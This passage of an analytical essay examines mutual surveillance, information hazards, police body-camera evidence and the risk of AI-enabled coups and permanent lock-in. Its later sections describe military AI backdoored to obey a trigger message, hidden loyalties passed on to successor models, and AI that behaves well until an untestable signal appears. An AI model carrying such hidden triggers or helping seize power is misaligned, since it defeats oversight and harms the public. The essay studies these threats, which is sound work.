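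Surveillance can't stop a dangerous activity if nobody knows that it is dangerous. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, and he was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. The American weapons scientists who ran the Castle Bravo test in 1954 were as well placed as anyone could be to check one another's work, but they expected the bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

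Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet whose inhabitants have never seen fire and would not recognise an attempt to start one. Its air is carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, and its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. With a little oxygen and an intense spark, one inhabitant could ignite the sand, and the burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen that would keep the fire going. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry. If he is right, people could watch a neighbour prepare the spark without realising it was dangerous. A superintelligent system might discover the danger first and tell them what to watch for, but in a society without secrets, everyone would then also learn how to start the fire.

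### What an open society would publish

Total openness would spread dangerous technical knowledge that a government could keep secret under one-way surveillance. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. In a transparent society, that information would include methods for making weapons, unrepaired flaws in software and the weights of powerful AI models, which are the numbers needed to run a copy.

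In the easy-nukes story, few physicists will stop publishing unless Szilard explains why they should, but explaining tells more people how to make the bomb. The real Szilard persuaded some colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission before wartime secrecy began, although others objected that science should be open. In a fully transparent society he could not have tried this, because anyone in the world could have looked up the idea once he had written it down or mentioned it to Albert Einstein.

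Secrets are hard to keep in any society because a single person can reveal them. Bostrom and his co-authors call one version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". If many well-meaning people each judge whether publishing something would do more good than harm, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If 100 scientists know a secret and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. Openness would make disclosure certain and immediate, whereas secrecy might delay it, and even a month's delay could matter if defences were nearly ready.

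Attempts at secrecy can also backfire. In 2011, two research teams produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. An American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details. It later reversed its advice, and both journals published in 2012. Bostrom thinks the dispute may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. This is evidence against loud and half-hearted censorship, but weaker evidence against secrecy in general because, as he notes, nobody would have heard of the successful cases.

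There are two serious arguments for publishing information about a threat. More people can work on a defence if they know about the threat, and a government that justifies harsh measures with secret information is hard to hold to account. The first argument depends on whether defenders can use the information faster than attackers can. The American magazine *The Progressive* relied on the second in 1979, when it published an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy.

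Software flaws are a good test of that, because defenders can often repair them completely. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations received access. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the model's skill at writing exploits (working attacks based on a flaw) as one of the main reasons for limiting its release. An earlier Anthropic model had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times.

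The model also made expertise less necessary. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. More than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, so the researchers thought it would be irresponsible to describe them. For some, they published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. When they release the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that they had the document when they published the hash.

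Repairs have been slow. VulnCheck, a security company, reported 37,966 findings by early November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the analysis with Anthropic's own figures and concluded that some of the criticism misreads them. The public list covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out anything that companies such as Microsoft repair quietly in their own products. Later that month, EconoTimes gave more favourable figures in *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, 629 were confirmed as repaired, which left about seven in eight still open.

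In a transparent society, the model and every one of those flaws would have been public on the day the model found them. Maintainers could have started work sooner, but they were already short of time, and according to VulnCheck, the maintainers of one widely used program, curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Attackers need only one exploitable flaw and do not have to check the rest. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will be able to fix mistakes before they release new code, but warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". Most of the damage from openness would occur during that transition.

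Publishing the weights would be harder to undo than publishing a flaw. By October 2026, Anthropic was offering security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer automatic blocks for those who qualified. It could do this only because the models run on computers that it or its partners control. Anyone who has the weights can run a private copy, remove its safeguards and keep using it even if the company later regrets the release.

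A transparent society could at least see who had looked up a dangerous recipe, but notorious recipes also attract curious people. If ten million people read one and all 8,000 plotters were among them, only one reader in 1,250 would be a plotter. The society could keep such recipes secret instead. Some group would then have to decide what was too dangerous to publish, and because the public could not fully check its decisions, surveillance would no longer be mutual on the subject where that mattered most.

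### Mapping the dangers and building defences

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but a black one destroys the civilization that draws it. Ćirković objects that this makes technology look more random than it is. He argues that new technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map the possibilities in advance, identify the black balls and avoid developing those technologies. He compares this to a mechanic, who can see which parts of a car are likely to fail without knowing every part.

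However, the mechanic has seen thousands of broken cars, while nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by its own invention. Ćirković replies to those who think the task too complex that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, though he admits this does not show that the problem can be solved. A good map would also be an information hazard, since it would tell an attacker where to look. Nielsen writes that the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told a writer there was a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. A physicist read the interview and worked out a design from that hint, though the nuclear material was still difficult to obtain. A map would therefore be safest if only a few people could see it, but a transparent society could not restrict access in this way.

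Bostrom has a less ambitious proposal that requires only a rough idea of which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. Under his principle of differential technological development, researchers and funders would slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. For example, he suggests holding back methods that make it easier to enrich uranium, and promoting better air filters and outbreak monitoring. The order matters because, as Nielsen points out, whether a recipe is ruinous depends on the conditions in which it is used. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune.

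*The Transparent Society* doubts that defences can keep up, at least in biology, because the human body can be attacked in so many ways. On this view, surveillance is the defensive technology. But vaccines, masks and clean air need only block enough routes of infection to stop an epidemic from growing. The better objection to relying on such defences is that they have to be in place everywhere before the attack, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. A vaccine discovered on the same day as the virus would not save people who had not yet received it.

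Defences and restrictions on access would greatly reduce the burden on surveillance. If defences stopped 99 per cent of launched attacks from becoming catastrophes, the police would have to intercept 99.87 per cent of the 8,000 attempts instead of 99.9987 per cent, and so could miss 100 times as many. If, in addition, only one person in 1,000 had the skill and equipment to make an attempt, and such people were no more likely than others to be undeterrable, there would be eight attackers in the world. Even without surveillance, the defences would then give a 92 per cent chance that none succeeded.

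Bostrom lists several ways to restrict access in biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms could screen staff more thoroughly and improve their systems for reporting concerns. The United States already vets people who work with certain pathogens, a practice that became more important after the anthrax letters of 2001. But an attacker can look for a country with weaker rules, and the rules mostly cover samples of organisms, while information is increasingly the greater danger. Bostrom also expects these restrictions to work only until the technology becomes easy enough for an average person to use, which may take several years. AI could make that happen much sooner, as it did for the engineers who woke up to a finished exploit.

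Some inventions may be extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technologies exist. Nielsen calls these "dominant" recipes for ruin. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He takes self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings more seriously, since early life spread across the planet in a somewhat similar way. He thinks the only protection against a dominant recipe may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. If that failed and the recipe became easy to follow, interception would be the only protection left, and it would need the full 99.9987 per cent success rate.

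## Watching the watchers: whether openness restrains power

Supporters of mutual surveillance think a police force that could stop nearly every secret attack would be safe as long as everyone could watch what it did. That depends on whether powerful people behave better when others can see them, and on whether anyone can punish them when they don't.

### Brin's case for looking back

Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* restates his book's argument in reply to a critic. He argues that markets, science and democracy work well to the extent that buyers, scientists and voters know what is going on. He expects the powerful to keep watching whatever the law says, because elites write the privacy laws and exploit every exception, and he challenges his opponents to name one occasion when elites let themselves be blinded. Since hiding fails, he concludes, people can stay free only by watching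 whoever is watching them. In a comment under Techdirt's *Transparency Isn't A Substitute For Privacy* (2008), he wrote that citizens who insist on looking back may see enough to keep elites careful about pushing them too far, though he does not claim that this works perfectly.

Brin also expects openness to protect some privacy. In a restaurant, people rarely lean over to listen to the next table, because the diners there would notice. If paper screens separated the tables, an eavesdropper could put an ear to the paper and nobody would know. The analogy works because diners are roughly equal: a diner can embarrass a nosy stranger, but probably not a secret policeman who wants people to know he is listening.

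### Schneier's objection

Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, argues that information is worth more to people who already have the power to use it. A police officer who stops you and reads your identity card can search for you in databases, open a record on you or put you on a watchlist. Reading the officer's card in return gives you no comparable power. Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them.

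Suppose the citizen's exponent is 1 and the officer's is 2. If each learns 10 facts about the other, the facts are worth 10 to the citizen and 100 to the officer. If each learns 20, they are worth 20 and 400, so the officer's advantage grows from 10:1 to 20:1 even though both have disclosed the same amount. These exponents are only illustrative, since Schneier does not try to measure anyone's, but they show how equal openness could widen an existing inequality. Better AI on one side would act like a larger exponent.

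Schneier still wants people to watch the powerful. He favours cameras on police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists. He describes a 2005 case in which New York police arrested a 17-year-old over a shooting, and the boy secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned him. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered the boy seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced a perjury charge. Schneier concludes that forced openness is generally good in government, where it narrows the gap in power, but generally bad among ordinary people, where it widens it.

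### What Brin's reply answers

Brin replies that secrets, too, are worth more to the powerful, so a secretive society would give them an even greater advantage. He says that citizens can increase their own power by joining organisations that pool their influence, and by setting elites against one another, such as regulators against tycoons or unions against managers. He adds that when police arrest people for recording them, judges throw out the cases "every time".

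Pooling information is a good answer to part of the objection. One citizen can do little with an officer's name, but an organisation with thousands of complaints can look for patterns in them. After an Illinois court ruled in 2014 that records of police misconduct complaints were public, a non-profit group, the Invisible Institute, turned Chicago's records into a database. *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the group found 111,698 civilian complaints between January 2000 and June 2015, of which investigators had upheld only 2.1 per cent. The group learned this without Chicago's residents having to open their own lives to the police.

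Such gains may not last. Schneier (2013), in *Power and the Internet*, argues that loosely organised people are often the first to benefit from a new technology, but that governments and large companies eventually learn to use it, and it then magnifies the greater power they already have. He says that crowds sometimes win on a single issue and then become unorganised again.

Brin gives no figures to support "every time", and the claim is hard to reconcile with his view that privacy laws never work. If judges can make police tolerate a camera, perhaps they can also make police get a warrant before reading someone's messages. He could answer that the rule on filming is easier to enforce, because people know when police have arrested them for filming but may never learn that an agency has read their messages.

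Brin's best point is that if cameras should point only at elites, somebody has to define who the elites are, and he expects elites to control that definition. This is a small problem for public officials, such as a police officer on duty or a minister at work, because their power comes from the job, but it is a much larger problem for a billionaire, a political donor or the head of an AI company.

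Brin and Schneier agree about watching the police but disagree about whether ordinary people should be equally exposed. Brin shows that secrecy helps the powerful, but not that exposing everyone else restrains them. The case for universal mutual surveillance therefore needs another reason to watch ordinary people, such as catching someone plotting in a garage.

Openness also does little against abuses that never depended on secrecy. McCluskey's *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* gives the example of campaign contributions that reward politicians for limiting sugar imports. If such a limit cost each of 100 million households $10 a year and the $1 billion were divided among 5,000 growers, each grower would gain $200,000 a year and have a strong reason to support the politicians responsible. Few households would change their vote over $10, even if they could watch every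 meeting. McCluskey adds that large parts of the population openly supported slavery, apartheid and witch burnings. He suspects that novelists like Brin overrate the danger of secret plots because good stories need villains.

### A scheme that stops halfway

Officials may never accept being watched as closely as they watch the public. The technology site Techdirt objected in 2008 that officials who want more cameras on the streets will not want them in police headquarters. It noted that the Bush administration was eavesdropping on electronic communications without explaining how its programmes worked.

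A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Transparent Society* expected the scheme to be only partly implemented, with some people exempt from surveillance. Officials would cite national security, and might also claim that cameras were too expensive or impractical on a few private islands where the most important people lived. Those with exemptions could then watch everyone else without being watched, and would use this against anyone who tried to organise opposition to the arrangement.

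The essay answers that the excuse about cost would not be believable, because any system cheap enough to cover a whole society would be cheap enough for a rich person's island. Cameras there could store their recordings until they had a connection. The author is less sure about national security, and might abandon the whole idea if wargames showed that a country could not do without secret services. Otherwise, the author would undo any scheme that stalled. But even if the scheme's beneficiaries agreed, nobody could be sure of deleting every copy of its recordings.

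It may be safer to build mutual surveillance in an order that makes stopping halfway less harmful. Another commenter suggests that supporters should now concentrate on watching the authorities, since surveillance of everyone else is already much more common. A country that began with police stations and ministries and then stopped would have roughly the arrangement Schneier recommends, while one that began with streets and phones would be left with Brin's police-run city. But governments usually decide the order, and most have started with the streets.

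Police body cameras are a partial form of mutual surveillance that already exists. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, point out that the cameras face away from the officers who wear them. Many cameras also have to be switched on by the officer, who can easily claim to have forgotten. The police usually keep the recordings. In New York, according to journalists cited by Çubukçu and colleagues, the police withheld video evidence and paper records from the city's civilian complaint board in at least a couple of cases, although the law required them to cooperate. The share of complaints upheld doubled when the board's investigators had the footage.

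### Trials of police cameras

If knowing they are on camera is enough to restrain officers, body cameras should reduce the use of force even when the police keep the recordings. In the first randomised trial, in Rialto, California, in 2012, use of force fell by about 50 per cent and complaints by about 90 per cent.

A much larger trial in Washington, DC, found no such effect. For *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock worked with the city's police department, which randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and left another 1,035 without them, introducing the cameras district by district in 2015 and 2016. Officers assigned cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, so the two groups did differ in how much they recorded.

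The researchers estimated that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year (95 per cent confidence interval from 97 fewer to 245 more) and 57 more complaints (from 23 fewer to 137 more). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The results are compatible with a modest benefit but provide no evidence of one.

One possible explanation is that residents were already filming the police with their phones, so another camera made little difference. Yokum and colleagues checked the use of force at night, when fewer other cameras can record events, and again found no effect, though they had not planned this test in advance. Officers without cameras might also have behaved better around colleagues who wore them, since the two groups attended about a third of calls together. But neither group's record changed noticeably after the cameras arrived.

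A third possibility, which is harder to exclude, is that cameras made officers use less force but report a larger share of it. The two changes would then have cancelled out in the figures, which came from officers' own reports. The researchers thought it implausible that cameras had a large effect on unreported force and almost none on reported force.

Later reviews are slightly more favourable. Lum and colleagues combined 30 studies and found that cameras reduced complaints by 16.6 per cent, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 30 per cent. They estimated that use of force fell by 6.8 per cent, but the interval ran from a 19.5 per cent fall to a 7.9 per cent rise. Fewer complaints could mean that officers behaved better, or that people were less willing to complain when a recording might contradict them. They also found signs that cameras reduce force more when officers have little choice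 about when to record.

Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, reached similar estimates from 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them on cameras. Use of force fell by 11 per cent and complaints by 18 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. These averages are weaker evidence about cameras than those of Lum and colleagues because they combine cameras with training and other reforms.

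Small average effects may hide larger ones where officers have more discretion. A study by Headley, Baker and Kang (2025), which Georgetown University's *Technology & Justice* summarises, compared American police agencies as they adopted cameras at different times. Arrests of Black people fell, particularly for alcohol-related offences, where officers have a lot of discretion. They did not fall comparably for more serious crimes, and white arrest rates did not change significantly overall.

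Cameras seem to matter more after an incident, when someone outside the police can use the footage. Chicago introduced them district by district between June 2016 and December 2017. Çubukçu and colleagues used the staggered dates to study 2,117 complaints handled by a civilian office or its predecessor. The office is independent of the police and can view the footage directly. Investigators upheld 15.4 per cent of complaints without cameras, and cameras raised that share by 9.9 percentage points.

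Some of that increase might come from a change in who complained. Suppose the cameras deterred 16.6 per cent of complainants, in line with the review by Lum and colleagues, and that investigators would have rejected all of their complaints. The share upheld would then rise from 15.4 to 18.5 per cent even if investigators judged the remaining cases as before. That would explain about a third of the effect, so most of it probably reflects better evidence.

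The Chicago figures also show that better evidence did not remove the racial gap in outcomes. Before the cameras, investigators closed 53 per cent of Black complainants' cases for lack of proof, compared with 38 per cent of white complainants' cases. Afterwards, the figures were 18 and 16 per cent, but investigators still upheld 45 per cent of white people's complaints and only 31 per cent of Black people's. These are raw percentages, and the cases may have differed in other ways. But people can agree about what a recording shows and still disagree about whether it shows misconduct.

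Two American research organisations, the Council on Criminal Justice and the National Policing Institute, conclude that cameras work best in police forces that already have strong accountability systems. R Street's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (2025) recommends statewide rules on when officers must record and who can see the footage, along with independent oversight by civilian review boards. The Chicago results support this advice, although Lum and colleagues found that research had not directly tested whether cameras strengthen accountability.

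### When bystanders film officials

Bystander video is harder to study because researchers cannot randomly assign which police encounters passers-by film. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, and two from Minneapolis had very different outcomes.

In May 2020, a teenager filmed a police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck. Floyd died, and the police at first described his death as a medical incident. State prosecutors charged the officer within days, and a jury convicted him of murder the following year.

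In January 2026, federal officers in the same city shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, during protests against immigration enforcement. Trump administration officials quickly portrayed him as an armed man who meant to harm the officers, and the homeland security secretary called him a domestic terrorist. Pretti had brought a gun, but *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents involved in his killing* (Biesecker and VanCleave, 2026) reports that bystanders' videos show only a mobile phone in his hand. Nine months later, no footage had emerged of him brandishing a weapon or attacking the officers in the moments before they killed him.

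The videos let the public check the official account, but the federal government held much of the other evidence. It withheld witness statements and body-camera footage from Minnesota's investigators in the cases of Pretti and Renee Good, whom a federal officer had shot in her car earlier that month. Minnesota sued the Justice Department. ABC News' *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in protest shooting deaths* (2026) reports that state and local investigators received hard drives of evidence and Good's car in July. By late October, federal prosecutors had disclosed that they were no longer sharing evidence with the state. Edwards and Wild's *Alex Pretti’s family say they have no answers nine months after* (2026) reports that Pretti's parents accuse the Justice Department of violating their rights under a federal law for victims.

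When the hard drives arrived in July, nobody faced charges over any of the at least eight deaths since the enforcement campaign began in 2025. Prosecutors had charged two immigration agents over nonfatal incidents in Minnesota. They accused one of pointing a gun at two people in a car, and the other of assault and falsely reporting a crime, after he allegedly fired through the front door of a house and wounded a man inside.

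With an open archive, the investigators could have watched the officers' footage on the day of each shooting, and the public could have watched federal officials decide whether to cooperate. But the archive would not have given the investigators Good's car or forced the officers to answer questions.

The dispute also tests Brin's hope that rival elites will restrain one another. Minnesota's attorney general and the chief prosecutor in Minneapolis answer to local voters, so they had reasons to challenge the federal government. They obtained a great deal of evidence by challenging it, but only after half a year, and the federal government could still stop sharing.

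### From exposure to punishment

A recording is most likely to lead to punishment if more than one institution can act on it. The Rodney King tape led to convictions only at the second trial, in federal court. In Minneapolis in 2026, the state pursued the case while the federal government held back. A country with a single chain of command over its police, prosecutors and courts would have no second institution to act if the first did not.

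Independent institutions also need evidence that the accused do not control. News organisations could show the bystanders' videos of Pretti's death because the government did not own them. State investigators went months without the officers' own footage. The public learned little from Chicago's misconduct files until a court opened them and an outside group tallied their contents. If a free press and independent groups can keep their own copies of evidence, officials gain less by withholding theirs.

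The people who make the recordings need protection too. In 2007, Boston police arrested a lawyer, Simon Glik, for using his phone to film them arresting another man. A court dismissed the charges, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that he had a constitutional right to film. The city paid him $170,000 the next year. Brin would have predicted this outcome, but it took more than four years. An officer who arrests a witness can also end the recording immediately, whatever a judge decides later. Fixed cameras and automatic uploads would make this tactic less useful, provided the police could not switch them off.

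Elections can remove officials whom no court will convict, but only if enough voters object to what they see. Voters also need some privacy, because if people can prove how they voted, others can pay or punish them for it. David Brin, who wrote *The Transparent Society*, credits the programmer Vitalik Buterin with pointing out this danger. Universal mutual surveillance would therefore need to exempt the polling booth. Otherwise, a government could identify its opponents from their ballots and punish them before the next election. Even with a secret ballot, a government that controlled the courts and the counting of votes could let citizens watch everything it did and still stay in power.

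## Seizing and keeping power when one side's AI understands more

A government in that position would be even safer if its AI understood the recordings better than anyone else's. Schneier argued against Brin that the same facts are more useful to the powerful. Better AI would give the government a second advantage, because it would also learn facts from the recordings that others missed.

### What a better AI gets from the same recordings

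Suppose every citizen can search every recording, including recordings of ministers and police, but the government's AI finds patterns that the public's AI misses. Anthropic created a similar gap in 2026 when it let only selected organisations search public code with Mythos Preview.

The government could start by working out who its opponents are. Suppose 1 per cent of adults would join a movement against it, and certain habits, such as leaving a phone at home or no longer joking about ministers, are each twice as common among these people as among everyone else. An AI that recognises four such habits can pick out people who show all four, each of whom has a 14 per cent chance of being an opponent. An AI that recognises ten can pick out people who show all ten, each of whom has a 91 per cent chance of being one. This calculation treats the habits as independent, but real habits overlap, so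 the better AI would have a smaller advantage than calculated here.

Ten equally good clues would be almost useless for finding Bostrom's one-in-a-million plotters, since someone who matched all ten would still have only a 0.1 per cent chance of being one. Political opponents are easier to find because there are far more of them, and a harsh government may not mind punishing some innocent people. A society could therefore face the political dangers of mass surveillance well before it got much protection against mass murderers.

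Once the government knows who its opponents are, it can look for signs of what they will do next. Before a march, people print placards, hire vans and ask colleagues to swap shifts, and an AI trained on every earlier march in the archive could recognise the combination. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes a simple version in China. When a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes grievances to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. In an open society, the marchers could watch the police too, but if their AI could not tell a planned crackdown from a routine exercise, they would not learn of the crackdown until officers arrived.

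The government may need to stop very few people. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins a riot once enough others have joined. A crowd of 100 might include one person who will start alone, another who will join if one person is already taking part, another who will join if two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 then riot. But if the police remove the person who was waiting for one other, nobody joins the first rioter.

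With an AI that could estimate these thresholds, a government would know whom to remove and would not have to use force. It could offer that person a promotion in another city, or make sure two organisers heard what each had said about the other. Everyone could see the promotion in the archive, but the reason for it would exist only in the calculations of the government's AI. A strict version of universal mutual surveillance would make those calculations public too, but that would help only if somebody else had an AI that could interpret them.

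The public would be worse off if everyone, including journalists and judges, relied on a single AI to tell them what the archive showed. Whoever controlled that AI could hide a meeting without forging or deleting anything, by having the AI leave it out of its answers. Any citizen could still play the recording, but they would have to know which one to look for. Fifty million people produce about 438 billion hours of recordings a year. If ten of those hours showed a minister planning a coup, reporters who watched 1,000 hours chosen at random would have about a one in 44 million chance of seeing any of it. If they chose only from the recordings of 500 senior officials, the chance would rise to about one in 440. They would do better to put the same question to several AI systems from different makers and compare the answers.

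### Taking power without many helpers

Taking over a country requires more than understanding the archive. Coups have also needed soldiers who obey, officials who keep the ministries running, and participants who keep quiet beforehand. If each participant has an independent 5 per cent chance of warning somebody, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has a 77 per cent chance.

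*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could make most of these people unnecessary. The paper considers a period in which AI research produces a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Even dictators now depend on supporters who can desert or overthrow them. If drones and robots replaced soldiers and police, and AI ran the bureaucracy, a leader could have forces that followed every order and never changed sides.

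Several kinds of people might use automated military forces to seize power. A head of government could turn them against the legislature. Employees of the company that built them could insert hidden instructions. A foreign enemy could hack them, which would be more attractive than bombing them because the attacker would gain an army. The paper adds that a company at the technological frontier might quickly build an automated force of its own.

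Hidden instructions would be especially hard for an open society to detect. An engineer could train a military AI to obey its lawful commanders until it received a certain message, and then to obey the engineer. Cameras would only show the engineer typing. The evidence would be in the training data and the AI's internal workings, where only a skilled inspector with good tools might find it. If the same AI then helped to build its successors, it could pass on the hidden loyalty.

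Plotters who relied on AI would also put themselves at risk. They would have to give it enough power to defeat everyone else, and if its goals turned out to differ from theirs, they would have few human allies left to help them control it.

Surveillance could also prevent a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that it could help authoritarian governments identify dissenters, but could also help stop a group plotting to concentrate power in its own hands. Which effect is larger depends mainly on what the plotters have to do before they try to take power.

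A plot that needs a lot of equipment is relatively easy to expose. The paper calculates that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar, so somebody might build such a swarm quickly and secretly. (It gives the volume of a 4 by 4 by 2 centimetre box as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32, so the swarm would need two hangars.) But in a society with cameras in every building, people could see the factory, its suppliers and the hangars, and would probably have time to react.

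A plot to change an existing army's instructions leaves much less for surveillance to detect. If a president openly orders an automated police force to close parliament, there is no secret to expose, and the outcome depends on whether the force obeys. Surveillance is therefore most useful against outsiders who still need helpers or hardware, provided that somebody else can recognise the signs and send enough force to stop them. A society would lose much of this protection as it automated its army, especially if the person in command also had the best AI.

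### Staying in power for a very long time

Past dictatorships have usually ended or changed within a few generations. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) recounts two explanations from the economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter on the threat of totalitarianism. Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, since a new leader might want something different from the last one. He also argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. On this account, a totalitarian regime would be much more stable if its leader did not die and it had no freer neighbours.

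The importance of succession is uncertain. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which the same paper cites, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. The gain is small presumably because most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging. A longer-lived leader would matter more in a regime that had already dealt with the threat of coups and invasions.

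*AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all of these sources of change. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution run by such AI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

To do this, the institution would need a record of its goals that did not decay. It could store an entire AI mind that had learned its founders' views in detail, and consult it on difficult cases. With an ancient scripture, by contrast, nobody can ask the writers what they would think of a new technology. Digital error correction would keep copies of the mind exact, and storing them around the world would protect them from local disasters.

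The institution would also need AI workers that stayed loyal. They would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might change their goals. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested state, or put important questions to many fresh copies and follow the majority. If each of 11 copies independently had a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority had drifted would be only about 0.03 per cent. But voting protects only against random drift, because if one copy found an argument against the regime convincing, the other ten probably would too. The paper suggests that a sufficiently cautious institution could prevent its AI from encountering such arguments, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy and technology.

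Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone else from overthrowing it. The paper assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and considers the extreme case in which one loyal AI watches each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person all year would cost $87,600, and watching everyone would cost about $730 trillion, more than six times the world's present output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. For watching one person to cost $140 a year, Bostrom's figure for the High-tech Panopticon, the price of computing would have to fall about 630-fold from its 2022 level, which would take 11 years at the fastest rate and 36 at the slowest.

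According to the paper, the institution probably would not need such close surveillance. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space to found one. It would have little reason to censor ideas, because people who disagreed with it could not threaten it. It would also have little to fear from letting them watch what it did.

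The same methods could protect a good system. The paper suggests that an institution might be stable against every change except the kinds it endorses, such as the result of a vote. A democracy could use loyal AI to make sure that elections always took place and losers always left office. But its founders would have to decide correctly which kinds of change to allow, since later generations might be unable to add more.

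### How much the lock-in argument assumes

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that such institutions are feasible but only briefly discusses whether anyone would build one. Its most confident claim is about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because that society could stop changing altogether. It presents the arguments about storage and defence as solid and the argument about loyalty as less certain, since it cannot rule out every way an AI's goals might drift.

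Loyalty is a problem from the start, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. The paper argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem, because it would need AI only about as capable as humans and, with no competitors, could test it for as long as it liked. This assumes that the institution is already dominant. If it had relied on AI to get there, it would have had to trust that AI during the race, when it had the least time for testing.

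Testing can also fail, because an AI could behave perfectly until it received a signal that its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The paper suggests supervising the AI closely whenever such an unusual signal appears, and examining its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. It predicts that such examination will become possible, but acknowledges that future AI may be too complex to understand.

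Even a loyal system could have flaws that outsiders exploit. Cybersecurity is the main uncertainty in the paper about how much control a regime would need, because a single hack might cause worldwide damage if power were highly centralised. In a more decentralised world, the same attack might disable one government and leave the others running.

The assumption of dominance matters most because, if several powers of similar strength remained, a regime could still lose a war, and its citizens could still see that people elsewhere lived better. Lock-in on this scale therefore requires one power to defeat or absorb the others, or most of the world's powers to agree to set up a joint institution. According to the paper, AI could make such an agreement easier, since countries could build AI systems to enforce it.

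### Evidence from China

No government has anything like the powers that lock-in would require, but research on China gives some idea of what weaker AI does for a regime already in office. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 episodes of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after local unrest. This makes the AI's effect hard to measure, because the places that buy the most AI are often those that had the most unrest to begin with.

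Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Rain, thunder and similar conditions affect whether protests take place, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They compared how strongly the weather affected unrest in prefectures (administrative areas below the provinces) whose police had bought different amounts of AI. Where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely figures vary), the effect of protest-friendly weather was about a quarter smaller. In the simplest version of the analysis, the result was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, but it was stronger after they allowed for differences in population.

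When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the weather effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. This supports the view that governments gain power mainly from interpreting recordings, since cameras still record without AI. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also had no detectable effect, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run places buying more technology.

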